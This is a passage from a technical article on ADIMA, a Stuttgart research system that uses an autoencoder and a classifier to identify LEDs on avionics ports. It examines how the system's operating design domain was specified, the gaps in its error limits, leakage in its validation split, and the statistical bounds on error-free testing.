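# Specifying the operating domain and test coverage of a neural network that detects connected devices in aviation and medicine

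## What peripheral detection, an operating domain and test coverage are

Peripheral detection is the task of identifying which device is connected to each port of a computer. A peripheral here is any device wired to an input/output port, such as a lamp, a motor, a sensor or an electrode on a patient's skin. A USB mouse is trivial to detect because it contains a chip that transmits its type when it is plugged in. A bare light-emitting diode (LED) has no such chip, so software must distinguish it from a motor, for example, by how each behaves electrically. Engineers have begun to use small neural networks for this. Before anyone can rely on such a network in an aircraft or a hospital, somebody has to specify the conditions under which it must work and show that the tests covered them, which is harder than it looks even for a part as simple as an LED.

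In older airliners, most functions had their own computer. Under integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share a set of computers, and each runs in a partition, a share of memory and processor time that other functions cannot use. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) point out in *ML meets aerospace* that wiring mistakes can happen when several systems share one platform. Their system, ADIMA, built at the University of Stuttgart, identifies the LEDs of cabin and emergency lighting, and in its safety assessment they examined the effects of wrong identifications. If the software mistakes a red LED for a yellow one, the light is the wrong colour, a minor inconvenience with no safety effect. If it mistakes another part for an LED and starts to drive it, they see a potential fire hazard and grade the failure as catastrophic.

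*Using Neural Networks to Identify Wired Peripherals Connected to Integrated Modular Avionics* (2021), the conference paper that presented the approach behind ADIMA, describes how a computer can identify a lamp without the extra hardware of an identity chip. The computer sends a known current through the lamp, measures the voltage, and repeats this at other currents. LEDs of different colours need different voltages to carry the same current, so the resulting curve identifies the colour. Using a whole curve also means that a single bad measurement does not ruin the identification, as it would if only one point were measured.

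### Classifiers and autoencoders

In an invented example with two measurements instead of a full curve, a red LED shows 2.0 volts at 10 milliamperes and 2.2 volts at 40 milliamperes, so the network's input is the pair (2.0, 2.2). A blue LED gives (3.0, 3.2).

A classifier is a network that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, here red and blue. Suppose training has produced a simple one that averages the two voltages to get m, then computes a score of 4(2.6 − m) for red and 4(m − 2.6) for blue. For the red LED, m is 2.1, so the scores are 2 and −2. A final step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives e²/(e² + e⁻²) = 0.982 for red and 0.018 for blue. Engineers usually treat these values as probabilities and call the largest one the network's confidence.

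If someone connects a motor to the port, the measurement is (0.1, 0.9). The average is 0.5, the scores are 8.4 and −8.4, and the share for red is 0.99999995. The network has no output for "neither", and its shares add up to 1 for every input, so one of the listed colours always gets the largest share. The motor gets a higher confidence than the real red LED because its measurement lies further from the 2.6-volt line that separates red from blue. Any minimum confidence high enough to reject the motor would therefore also reject the LED.

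The real classifier in ADIMA, which covers four LED colours, behaved in much the same way. Luettig and colleagues fed it curves from motors and empty ports, and it misclassified every one, mostly with 100% confidence. Adding a "garbage class" for all other inputs requires training examples of everything that is not an LED. They tried such classes, among other methods, and found that these did not reliably detect foreign inputs.

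An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, worked better. In the invented example, the second voltage of an LED is always 0.2 above the first, so a single number can represent the pair. The network keeps the average m and rebuilds the pair as (m − 0.1, m + 0.1). A red LED with a slight measurement error might give (2.00, 2.24). The average is 2.12, so the network rebuilds the pair as (2.02, 2.22), and each value is off by 0.02. The mean of the squared differences, called the reconstruction error, is 0.0004. The network rebuilds the motor's pair as (0.4, 0.6), with each value off by 0.3, so the error is 0.09, which is 225 times as large. A threshold between the two errors stops the motor's measurements from reaching the classifier.

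The motor's curve is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A large reconstruction error suggests such an input, but a small one does not rule it out. For example, this autoencoder would reconstruct the measurements (1.0, 1.2) with zero error because they fit the one regularity the network captures, even though no LED in the training data showed voltages that low.

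### Operational domain and operational design domain

A developer has to state in advance the conditions under which the network must give right answers. The usual form for this statement is an operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the ODD to automotive safety, where it meant the set of conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely. For example, a car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses this example in proposing ODDs for AI systems in general.

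The driving standard SAE J3016 defines the ODD by operating conditions and gives examples such as geography, time of day and traffic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard never defines "operating condition" and does not relate the ODD to any wider domain. Shakeri starts from a list of attributes, each with its possible values. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of those values. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, such as "motorway", "no pedestrians" and "below 60 km/h". The ODD is the part of the OD in which every statement holds.

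Aviation uses the same two terms differently. In the 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the OD belongs to the whole system and comprises the conditions under which that system must function as intended. The ODD belongs to the machine-learning constituent, the part that contains the trained network, and refines the OD by giving parameters with their ranges and distributions. The aviation OD is therefore roughly what the driving standard calls an ODD. EASA uses the second layer because a description detailed enough for the system is too coarse for choosing training data. For example, "The lighting must work from 10 to 60 °C" is enough for a lighting system, but the developer of the network also needs to know how temperature shifts the voltages and in what proportions the data should contain cold, mild and hot measurements.

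*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the step from the OD to the ODD as allocating the domain from the system down to its layers, and notes that engineers understand this step less well where a layer contains machine learning than in conventional aircraft development. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for both domains because developers have no further guidance on how to define them. The official wording may still change. EASA (2026) put a third issue of the concept paper out for comment until 12 August 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on its first proposed AI regulations.

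*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* observes that developers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating domain, and a network can learn from examples instead. Requiring a complete ODD therefore means asking developers for the specification they were unable to write. This problem should be milder for LEDs, since the physics of a diode is well known.

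### A domain with two parameters

Suppose the developer of an LED detector lists two parameters, temperature T and cable length L, and specifies the domain as 10 °C ≤ T ≤ 60 °C and 0 m ≤ L ≤ 1 m. On a graph with T on one axis and L on the other, this domain is a rectangle. An LED at 25 °C on half a metre of cable lies inside it, and the same LED at 70 °C lies outside. Both parameters are sensible choices because they affect the voltage. An LED's voltage falls as it warms, and a cable adds resistance, with half an ohm adding 0.02 volts at 40 milliamperes.

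Next, a mechanic replaces the LED with one of the same colour from another manufacturer. The point on the graph stays in place because temperature and cable length have not changed, but the voltage curve shifts. The network's input is x = g(T, L, u), where u stands for everything else that affects the measurement, including the manufacturer, age, a corroded contact, the accuracy of the port and the kind of device. The specification restricts T and L, but x also depends on u. Two LEDs at the same point in the rectangle can therefore produce different inputs and different outputs, and tests that vary only temperature and cable length will not detect this.

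Shakeri describes a basic convention, the permissive assumption, by which an attribute missing from the specification may take any value. The fewer attributes a specification limits, the larger the domain the developer has to cover. Adding a limit on the LED's age shrinks the domain, and deleting the limit on cable length extends it to cables of any length. Under this assumption, the two-parameter specification even includes a motor at 25 °C on half a metre of cable. The developer means only LEDs like the ones measured, but then part of the boundary lies in the data set, where a reviewer who reads only the specification cannot check it.

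### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage measures how much of what should be tested has been tested, and the term means little unless one specifies what is to be covered.

Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that have a test. For example, ADIMA must identify each known LED colour and return an error for an unknown peripheral. Testing one curve per colour and one motor as the unknown peripheral would cover both parts of this requirement, but it would not be thorough.

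Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute, counted in statements or decision outcomes. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, it helps to reveal missing tests and unintended behaviour. This makes sense for hand-written software because different behaviour mostly means a different path through the code. A neural network's code consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single LED curve executes nearly all of it. Good and bad networks differ in the numbers used in those loops, which code coverage does not measure.

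A developer can measure coverage of the domain by cutting each parameter's range into intervals and counting how many of the resulting cells contain data. Five intervals each for temperature and cable length make 25 cells, and ten parameters with five intervals each make 9,765,625. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps and suggests such a division into hypercubes, which are cells with many dimensions. The agency asks for both representativeness and completeness, which favor different data. Representative data match the distribution expected in operation, so if a cabin is nearly always at 20 to 25 °C, they contain hardly any measurements at 60 °C. Complete data must contain every required value or combination of values, including rare ones.

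Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Researchers proposed it as a counterpart to code coverage, with neurons in place of lines of code. Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found that neuron coverage does not provide the same coverage of behaviour as line coverage.

### Assurance levels, arguments and defeaters

How much evidence a developer must provide depends on what a failure could do. Aviation grades this by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure may be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. The level depends on the use, so the same detection method can have two levels. ADIMA is at level D for cabin lighting and at level A for emergency lighting. Luettig and colleagues explain that, for conventional software, level D may require assurance only for the high-level requirements, while level C and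 above also require it for the detailed requirements that guide the coding.

Developers can set out that evidence as an assurance argument, a structured claim that the system is acceptable, broken down into premises until each one rests on a document, an analysis or a test result. In the argument for ADIMA, one claim is that the ODD is correct and complete. It rests on lists of factors that affect the electrical measurements, factors that affect the model and factors that make no difference, and on a definition of the remaining parameters with their ranges and distributions. A defeater is a specific doubt that undermines a step of the argument until someone answers it. An obvious defeater here is that a factor nobody thought of would be missing from all the lists, and nothing in the argument would reveal the gap.

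Every neural network that detects connected devices, in aircraft or in medicine, raises the questions of whether the list of parameters is complete and how much testing within the listed ranges is enough. More testing within those ranges cannot make up for a missing parameter. For example, a data set may contain a thousand samples for each of the 25 combinations of temperature and cable length, but include only new LEDs from a single manufacturer.

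## How the ADIMA system identifies a connected device and how its domain was written

ADIMA comes from a research group in Stuttgart that wants aircraft computers to configure themselves. In 2018, Aviation Today's *From Model-Driven Avionics System Development to 'Plug&Fly' Avionics* described the group's long-term aim of letting engineers develop only the function they need and get safety "for free". One obstacle was the complexity of configuring an IMA system.

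Annighoefer (2019) describes a platform built with this aim. At start-up, a central device maps the connections between the modules, finds the peripherals and sends out the matching applications. Most peripherals report an ID that gives their type. Older ones, such as analog temperature sensors, cannot do this, so someone has to enter by hand which module and interface each one is connected to.

The 2021 conference paper *Using Neural Networks to Identify Wired Peripherals Connected to Integrated Modular Avionics* compares several neural networks, trained on LEDs and electric motors, with a simpler least-squares method for identifying devices that have no ID. The least-squares method stores one reference curve per device, squares the difference between the measured curve and each reference at every point, and picks the device with the smallest sum. For example, if the references are (2.0,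 2.2) volts for a red LED and (3.0, 3.2) volts for a blue one, a measurement of (2.1, 2.3) volts gives 0.02 for red and 1.62 for blue, so the method picks red. The best network then ran as C code on an avionics module, which started the right application for each device in a fictional aircraft lighting system.

A least-squares method would be easier to certify because it is ordinary software. It would still need an operating domain, because the reference curves come from particular LEDs and somebody has to state which other LEDs they represent.

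According to the institute's list of papers, the University of Stuttgart's *Publikationen*, Luettig, Dallmann and Annighoefer published the first paper with ADIMA in its title in 2022. It covered automatic configuration and distributing tasks among modules. In 2023, Luettig and Annighoefer added autoencoders to identify aged, faulty and unknown peripherals. The article by Luettig and colleagues followed in November 2024 and used ADIMA as a case study in certification. Motors were among the devices to identify in 2021, but the 2024 classifier covers only LEDs, and the system has to reject motors.

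ADIMA does not appear in any later title on the list, which runs into 2026. Some of the same researchers have moved on to testing such software more generally. A 2025 paper by Luettig, Elsheikh and others is about finding worst-case inputs to machine-learning applications on avionics computers. The programme for a March 2026 meeting, ils-stuttgart's *Schedule*, includes a talk by Elsheikh on verifying systems that contain learned parts. The ADIMA project's public repository, ils-stuttgart's *ADIMA*, holds the data, requirements and source code.

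### One start-up, step by step

A worker connects the LEDs to the avionics modules when the aircraft is built. After that, ADIMA checks every port each time the system starts. The modules that the LEDs are plugged into, called proxy modules, take the measurements and identify the LEDs, and a host module assigns each LED its function.

The first program on the proxy module, the Recorder, sends a series of set currents through the port and records the voltage at each. (Another version of ADIMA sets the voltages and measures the currents, and uses its own networks.) Suppose the port holds a red LED and the Recorder reads 2.00, 2.08 and 2.20 volts at three currents. The software divides the voltages by 4, the highest voltage expected from an LED, which scales them to 0.500, 0.520 and 0.550 on a range from 0 to 1.

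The autoencoder then tries to reproduce the curve. Its three hidden layers have five, two and five nodes, so it must compress the whole curve into two numbers. Luettig and colleagues found during training that the curves of the four colours differ in only one feature and concluded that one number is enough to describe them. Because their network uses two, it may be able to reproduce some curves that no LED produces.

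If the autoencoder returns 0.504, 0.515 and 0.554, the reconstruction error is 0.000019. The software compares this error with a set of limits, which Luettig and colleagues derived from measurements on aged LEDs, failed LEDs, motors and empty ports:

| Device at the port | Published limit on the error | Equivalent error in volts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact LED | up to 0.00006 | up to 0.03 |
| Aged LED that still works | up to 0.0001 | up to 0.04 |
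| Faulty LED | up to 0.001 | up to 0.13 |
| Unknown peripheral | up to 0.1 | up to 1.3 |
| No class assigned | between 0.1 and 10 | 1.3 to 12.6 |
| Empty port | 10 or more | 12.6 or more |

The last column converts the limits into a form that is easier to picture. Each value is the square root of the error, multiplied by 4 to undo the scaling. This assumes that the software computes the error from the scaled values.

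An error of 0.000019 is within the range for an intact LED, so the curve goes on to the classifier, a small network with one hidden layer and a softmax output for red, green, blue and yellow. Another program, the Detector, converts the classifier's output into an ID. If the error is too large, a program called the Logger stores a maintenance message instead.

The proxy module sends its results to the host module, where the Allocator matches LEDs to tasks. In the laboratory version, one task needed two red LEDs, another needed two blue ones, and the most important needed one each of red, green and blue. After this matching, the system switches to normal operation and starts sending commands to the LEDs.

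Only the autoencoder and the classifier are neural networks. The other programs are conventional C code that developers can assure under DO-178C. Everything has to fit into a one-megabyte partition on an old single-core processor, which is one reason the networks are so small.

### What the error limits leave open

The limits assign no class to errors between 0.1 and 10. A device whose measured voltages stay between 0 and 4 volts cannot produce an error above 1, because the scaled inputs and the autoencoder's sigmoid outputs all lie between 0 and 1. An error of 10 requires readings of more than 12 volts. An empty port can produce such readings because no current can flow through it, so a current source connected to the port raises its voltage as far as its supply allows.

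Three blue LEDs in series, a common arrangement in lighting, would fall into the gap. If each LED needs 3.0 to 3.2 volts, the string needs 9.0 to 9.6 volts, or 2.25 to 2.4 after scaling. The autoencoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the error must be between 1.6 and 5.8. A short circuit could also fall into the gap. If the autoencoder reproduces a reading of 0 volts as the lowest LED curve, at about 2 volts, the error is 0.25.

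The gap does little harm if the software rejects every error above some limit, because it would then reject these devices too, and the mechanic would get a maintenance message without a diagnosis. The gap would matter more if a programmer coded the classes exactly as published and did not specify how to handle an error of 3.

The limits for intact and aged LEDs raise a different problem because they are less than 0.01 V apart. In the tests, the autoencoder mistook some new LEDs for aged ones and vice versa. How much this matters depends on what the software does with an aged LED. According to the operating concept, ADIMA sorts LEDs into "fully operational", "degraded", "worn", "defective" and "other", and identifies the colour only of those that are fully operational or degraded. The error limits use different names. If "aged" means "degraded", aged LEDs go to the classifier, which was right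 for only 83.3% of them in the tests. If it means "worn", the system reports them for maintenance and does not use them, even though they still light up.

The error measures how badly the autoencoder reproduced a curve, whatever the cause, rather than the device's age. A brand-new LED of a slightly different make could have an error of 0.00008 and count as aged. Luettig and colleagues caution that the values depend heavily on the hardware, the interfaces and the autoencoder. Anyone who retrains the network or moves it to another module would therefore have to determine the limits again.

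### Two uses and their hazards

ADIMA checks that the manufacturer installed the right LEDs in the cabin lighting and the right lamps in the emergency lighting, which passengers may need to find their way out. Luettig and colleagues assess three ways the system can fail.

The ADIMA system can fail passively, meaning it detects no peripherals and switches nothing on. In the cabin this has no safety effect, since the emergency lighting provides enough light. For the emergency lighting, a complete passive failure is graded as hazardous. A passive failure of a single detection is acceptable, as long as its cause does not affect the whole system at once.

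The system can also make wrong detections, which include errors about the condition of an LED as well as the mistaken colours and devices described earlier. If it takes a working LED for a broken one, someone replaces the LED too early, which is a minor effect. Missing a broken LED has a major effect, because the system then relies on a lamp that stays dark. The requirements are therefore stricter for missed broken LEDs, at less than 1%, than for false alarms, at 5%.

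The ADIMA system can also go out of control and send erratic commands to the peripherals. This is a potential fire hazard and therefore catastrophic, but it is attributed solely to the avionics hardware, which has its own safety assessment.

The most serious failure that the neural networks themselves can cause is therefore driving a foreign device as if it were a lamp. The assessment does not restrict this failure to emergency lighting, and a motor on a cabin-lighting port could overheat in the same way. Yet the cabin version has level D, the second lowest. For level D, Luettig and colleagues define the intended behaviour only by the data distribution and the required performance. Their requirements for handling unfamiliar inputs, including those on the autoencoder, are part of the definition for level A. ADIMA as a whole must still return an error for an unknown peripheral, but the cabin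 version needs less evidence for the part that does this.

Level D could still be justified if something else prevents the fire. In aviation, developers can build a higher-level system from lower-level parts if they use redundancy or monitoring. For example, a current limiter in each port might keep a wrongly driven motor from overheating. Without such a safeguard, level D looks too low for a system whose listed failures include a catastrophic one.

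For emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues want no single fault to disable the system. They require at least two proxy modules and suggest a safe mode in which the emergency LEDs turn on if the host stops sending commands. The design uses two types of hardware and separate networks for the two ways of measuring, which makes it less likely that all modules fail together. They also argue that the same error cannot affect all modules because each one measures its own LEDs.

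This last argument works for a random fault in one LED or one port but is weaker for a gap in the domain. Suppose an airline replaces all its emergency LEDs with a new production batch whose voltages are slightly higher. The modules measure different LEDs, but all the curves have shifted in the same direction, and all the networks learned from the old batch. If the domain doesn't cover the new batch and the networks reject the LEDs, the entire emergency lighting could fail passively, which is the hazardous case.

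### The published OD and ODD, line by line

Luettig and colleagues state both domains in a few sentences. Side by side, they look like this:

| | OD (whole system) | ODD (classifier) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device | LEDs of one manufacturer | LEDs of "known types" |
| Colours | red, green, blue, yellow | not listed |
| Current | 40 mA | up to 40 mA |
| Voltage | 2 to 4 V | 2 to 4 V |
| Temperature | 10 to 60 °C | not listed |
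| Humidity | 20 to 100% | not listed |
| Pressure | 70 to 105 kPa | not listed |

EASA expects the ODD to be more detailed than the OD, but here it is shorter and contains no distributions. Where the ODD omits a limit, it may inherit the one in the OD, so that 10 to 60 °C still applies. But under the permissive assumption that Shakeri describes, the classifier would have to work at any temperature, even 100 °C, and the ODD would cover more conditions than the OD it is meant to refine.

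"Known types" is also less precise than "one manufacturer", since it presumably means whichever types are in the training data.

Voltage is an unusual parameter for an ODD because it is the network's input, not a condition that affects the input. The software can check a voltage limit at every start-up, but the limit does little to describe the conditions. For example, a red LED that heats up from 20 to 60 °C may stay between 2 and 4 volts throughout while its curve moves away from those in the training data.

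The ODD also covers only the classifier, not the autoencoder that the classifier depends on to stop foreign inputs. An ODD for the autoencoder would have to include the devices it must reject as well as those it must accept.

In addition to the printed ODD, Luettig and colleagues drew up a longer table of possible ODD parameters, which they keep in the repository, and assessed how each affects the LEDs and ADIMA's performance. Their article contains enough evidence to ask whether they had good reason to leave several factors out of the ODD.

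They measured one LED per colour at different temperatures. The article gives the range as 30 to 65 °C in one place and 20 to 65 °C in another, and neither goes down to the 10 °C that the OD requires. The reconstruction errors stayed within the same order of magnitude, which they take as proof that temperature has no significant influence on the autoencoder. But on this evidence, temperature belongs in the ODD. The limits for intact and aged LEDs differ by a factor of less than two, so an error could cross from one class to the other and still be of the same order of magnitude. The classifier also misidentified some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures, which they say needs further inspection.

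The extra measurements covered only temperature and cable length, so humidity and pressure were presumably omitted based on analysis. That seems reasonable for a single measurement, since neither should much affect the voltage of a sealed LED. Over several years, humidity can corrode contacts and add resistance, but that effect would be better handled as a separate parameter.

**Cable length** is in neither the OD nor the ODD. Tests with cables of up to about one metre again showed no significant influence on the autoencoder, which is fair evidence for cables of that length. But the ODD sets no maximum, and an airliner cabin is much longer than a metre. A cable with a resistance of one ohm adds 0.04 volts at 40 milliamperes, as much as the total error allowed for an aged LED. The autoencoder might absorb part of this shift, but only a test with long cables would show how much.

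Ageing changes an LED's curve, and ADIMA checks for this at every start-up. In the argument for ADIMA, aged LEDs count as "off-nominal", meaning that their type is in the ODD but their characteristics have changed. However, the printed ODD does not specify the hours of use or loss of brightness after which the classifier no longer has to identify the colour correctly. The test LEDs were also aged artificially, with currents above the specification, and years of normal use may change the curve differently.

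The data cover 20 LEDs per colour, all of the same type and make, to capture the variation between individual LEDs. If all 20 came from one production batch, the data would show little of the variation between batches. The OD and ODD do not mention batches, so it is unclear whether an LED made two years later is still a "known type".

The reference curves come from laboratory equipment, whose accuracy differs from that of the avionics modules, so Luettig and colleagues also test the software on the actual hardware. They know that the error limits depend on the hardware and deliberately use two types of module, but the ODD includes neither type.

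A more complete ODD might specify one LED part number in four colours, up to 5,000 hours of use, 10 to 60 °C at the LED, at most one metre of cable, and module types A and B. The 5,000-hour figure is invented, and a real specification would also need distributions. A reviewer could ask for the data that support each item on such a list, which is impossible with "known types".

### Rejecting everything else

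Even an ODD like this would describe only what ADIMA has to accept. The system must also return an error for any other device, and Luettig and colleagues give motors, LEDs from other suppliers and LEDs of other colours as examples. The known LEDs form a limited group, and a developer can buy some and measure them. The possible inputs outside the ODD include heaters, sensors, fans, damaged cables, two LEDs on one port and products that nobody has designed yet. This group has no natural boundary, so a developer cannot take a representative sample of it or work out how much of it the tests have covered.

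To show that the system rejects foreign devices, a developer first has to think of the kinds of device that might be connected. Luettig and colleagues point out that no guidelines exist for this, so it is hard to check whether a developer has missed a kind.

The autoencoder reduces the developer's work because it is trained only on LEDs, so nobody has to list the alternatives. The developer still has to show that curves from other devices produce large errors, and a test with motors shows this only for motors.

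A stricter error limit shrinks the region of accepted curves but also rejects more good LEDs. Wrongly accepting a device and wrongly rejecting one are both serious in emergency lighting. If the limit is too loose, the system may drive a motor as a lamp, and if it is too strict, the emergency lights may stay off in a warm cabin or with a new batch of LEDs. Choosing the limit therefore requires knowing how much the curves of good LEDs vary, which depends on the factors missing from the ODD.

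Some foreign devices would pass at any useful limit. For example, three ordinary silicon diodes in series need a little over 2 volts, and their voltage rises with the current much as a red LED's does. Software that receives only the curve has to give the same answer for any two devices with the same curve, and a larger network or more training data cannot change this. In the tests, the autoencoder accepted a green LED of a different type whose curve was similar to that of a blue one.

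Luettig and colleagues conclude that extending the ODD to devices other than LEDs would require information beyond measurements. The device itself could provide this information, for example in an electronic data sheet. The University of Stuttgart list includes a 2022 paper by Werthwein, Darwesh and Annighoefer on using such data sheets to detect peripherals in an aircraft wing. For a bare LED, however, providing a data sheet would probably mean adding the kind of hardware that ADIMA was meant to avoid.

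Another source could be the aircraft's parts list. If only 30 other parts on board share the lighting ports' connector, those are the devices a mechanic could plug in by mistake, and a developer can measure all of them. This would not cover damaged cables or parts an airline adds later, but it would replace "any other device" with a list that someone can check.

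## What the ADIMA tests covered and what they left open

Luettig and colleagues tested ADIMA on about 4,000 current-voltage curves. These came from far fewer devices, because they measured most devices 20 times.

| Data set | Curves | Devices | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New LEDs | 1,600 | 20 in each of four colours | training and validation |
| Aged LEDs | 1,600 | not stated (400 curves per colour) | testing |
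| Motors | 400 | 20 | testing |
| Empty ports | 400 | none (apparently simulated, with 10% random noise) | testing |
| Broken LEDs | 4 | 4 | testing |
| Varied temperature and cable length | not stated | one LED per colour, plus three more green ones for the cables | robustness |

The classifier identified the colour of every new LED, but it failed on every motor and every empty port. It classified 83.3% of the aged LEDs' curves correctly, with about 267 errors in 1,600. The autoencoder rejected the motors and the other clearly foreign inputs. It was much worse at telling new LEDs from aged ones, labelling 14% of the new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of the aged LEDs as new.

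These rates describe each network separately. If the software stops every LED that the autoencoder labels as aged, an aged LED gets the wrong colour only when the autoencoder labels its curve as new and the classifier misreads it. The separate rates do not show how often both happen. If the autoencoder labels all the misread curves as aged, no aged LED gets the wrong colour. If it labels most of them as new, up to 16.5% of the aged curves lead to a wrong colour.

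The final test used the complete system with seven LEDs, three on one type of avionics module and four on the other. The system passed, running the right lighting tasks on the right LEDs. None of the three tasks needs a yellow LED, so a mistake about yellow might not have shown up.

### The perfect validation score

A developer normally divides the data into three parts. The network learns from the training data. The developer uses the validation data to choose a design and decide when to stop training, and keeps the test data untouched until the end to measure how well the finished network works.

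Luettig and colleagues did not set aside any of the 1,600 curves from new LEDs as test data. They put a random 320 of them (20%) into the validation set and trained the classifier until it got all 320 right, so any network that finished training would have had a perfect score. They also used validation accuracy to compare networks of different sizes, which favours a network that happens to suit those 320 curves.

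Another weakness of the random split is that the classifier had almost certainly trained on curves from every LED in the validation set. Each LED contributed 20 curves, of which on average 16 went into training and four into validation. The chance that all 20 curves of a given LED ended up in validation is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

This matters because repeated measurements of one LED are nearly identical. In an invented example, red LED number 7 shows 2.031 volts at 10 milliamperes. A minute later it might show 2.030 or 2.032 volts, while another red LED of the same make shows 2.060. A program that stored all the training curves and returned the colour of the closest one would identify LED number 7 correctly every time without having learned anything about red LEDs in general.

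To test the classifier on unseen LEDs, a developer would put all the curves from each LED in either the training set or the validation set, for example using 16 LEDs of each colour for training and four for validation. Five short training runs, each with a different four of each colour held out, would test all 80 LEDs. ils-stuttgart has published the annotated data, so another group could do this if the files record which LED each curve came from. The classifier may well classify unseen LEDs correctly, since LEDs of the same make and colour should have similar curves, but the perfect score is not evidence that it would.

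The aged LEDs may not fill this gap either. They gave 400 curves per colour, the same number as the original set of 20 LEDs measured 20 times each, which suggests that the team aged the same LEDs it had used for training.

Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, which describes a fault detector for the electrically driven valves in a space launcher's engine. Like ADIMA, the detector pairs an autoencoder with classifiers. Its data are simulated recordings of valve movements, cut into windows of 100 measurements. Each window starts ten measurements after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 90% of their content. Splitting the windows at random would have put near copies in both the training and test data. Basora and colleagues instead assigned whole recordings to training, validation or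 testing before cutting them into windows, and they kept another 900 recordings for a final test after the design was finished.

### What a test without errors can prove

Even if someone did test the classifier on unseen LEDs and it made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be above zero, because a short test can miss rare errors. If the classifier misreads a share p of all LEDs, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, an error-free result rules out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), called the 95% upper bound.

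| Independent tests, all without error | Error rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 320 | 0.9% |
| 1,600 | 0.2% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

A classifier that misreads one LED in eight has a 7% chance of reading 20 LEDs correctly in a row, so the bound for 20 tests is not too pessimistic.

The number of independent tests depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer wants to know whether ADIMA will recognise a new LED, each LED counts once, however often it is measured. There are then 20 tests for a single colour, or 80 for the average over all four colours. The bounds for 320 and 1,600 would apply only if every curve came from a different LED. For predicting whether ADIMA will recognise the next production batch, each batch counts once. If all the LEDs came from one batch, n is 1 and the bound is 95%, so the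 test shows almost nothing about other batches.

The assurance argument for ADIMA has a much stricter target of 100% accuracy with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which presumably means at most one error in a million. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3 million independent tests without an error. Testing a new LED every minute, day and night, would take almost six years.

Luettig and colleagues cite an earlier case of this problem in aviation, the certification rules for landing in poor visibility. These rules set a target of one in a million for errors such as touching down too close to the start of the runway. Nobody can fly millions of test approaches, so the rules require 90% confidence and accept two kinds of flight test. In the pass-or-fail method, the aircraft must complete at least 46 successful approaches. If none fails, the same formula at 90% confidence gives an upper bound of 4.9%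 on the failure rate, far above the one-in-a-million target.

The other method needs only 30 approaches. The crew records how far each one deviates from the ideal, and engineers calculate the probability of success from these deviations. A developer could do something similar for LEDs by measuring how far each curve lies from the boundary where the classifier would change its answer. Suppose 20 yellow LEDs lie on average 0.10 volts from the boundary with red, with a standard deviation of 0.02 volts. The average is then five standard deviations from the boundary. If the voltages follow a normal distribution, about 3 LEDs in 10 million fall on the wrong side, which would meet the target.

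However, this calculation depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which 20 LEDs are too few to show. It also assumes that future LEDs come from the same distribution. If a new batch lies 0.04 volts closer to the boundary, the margin shrinks to three standard deviations and the error rate rises to about 1,350 in a million.

The landing rules reduce this risk by requiring the tests to differ. The approaches must be spread evenly over three ground installations and cover a range of aircraft weights, balances and wind speeds. Measuring one LED 20 times on the same bench gives little variation, like landing 20 times on the same runway in the same weather.

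### The limits for new and aged LEDs

The requirement for judging an LED's health allows 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives. If a false positive is a new LED labelled as aged and a false negative is an aged LED labelled as new, the autoencoder's rates of 14% and 16.5% exceed both limits.

Luettig and colleagues find both results acceptable. They argue that small differences in manufacturing may also shorten a new LED's life, so labelling it as aged may not be entirely wrong. An aged LED labelled as new still lights up, so the mistake does no immediate harm.

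The argument about new LEDs is plausible, but the paper reports no test of it. Someone could run the flagged LEDs alongside the others to see whether the flagged ones fail sooner. If the two error rates are acceptable, the requirement was too strict and should change, along with the safety assessment behind it. Accepting the results without changing the requirement would mean that the 5% and 1% limits no longer determine which error rates are acceptable.

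No single limit on this autoencoder's error can meet both requirements on these data. A higher limit would label fewer new LEDs as aged, but it would let through at least as many aged LEDs as before, so the share let through could not fall below 16.5%. A lower limit would let through fewer aged LEDs, but the share of new LEDs labelled as aged could not fall below 14%. The developer would need a better autoencoder, a different measure of ageing or a looser requirement.

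The requirement can also be read more favourably. The hazard in the safety assessment is an LED that the system classifies as intact but that stays dark. If "false negative" means only this, aged LEDs that still work do not count, and the 16.5% is irrelevant. The evidence is then limited to the four broken LEDs, with one curve each. Even if the autoencoder detected all four, the true rate of missed failures could be as high as 52.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 broken LEDs without a miss.

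The 14% could also come from a few LEDs or from all of them. If it refers to all 1,600 curves from new LEDs, the autoencoder mislabelled 224 of them. These could be nearly all the curves of the same 12 LEDs, in which case a mechanic could solve the problem by replacing those 12. Or they could be spread evenly, so that every LED is labelled "aged" at about one start-up in seven. In an aircraft with 40 emergency lights, the system would then flag five or six of them at each start-up, usually different ones each time. Counting the mislabelled curves for each LED would show how the errors are distributed.

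### Starting from an acceptable rate of false alarms

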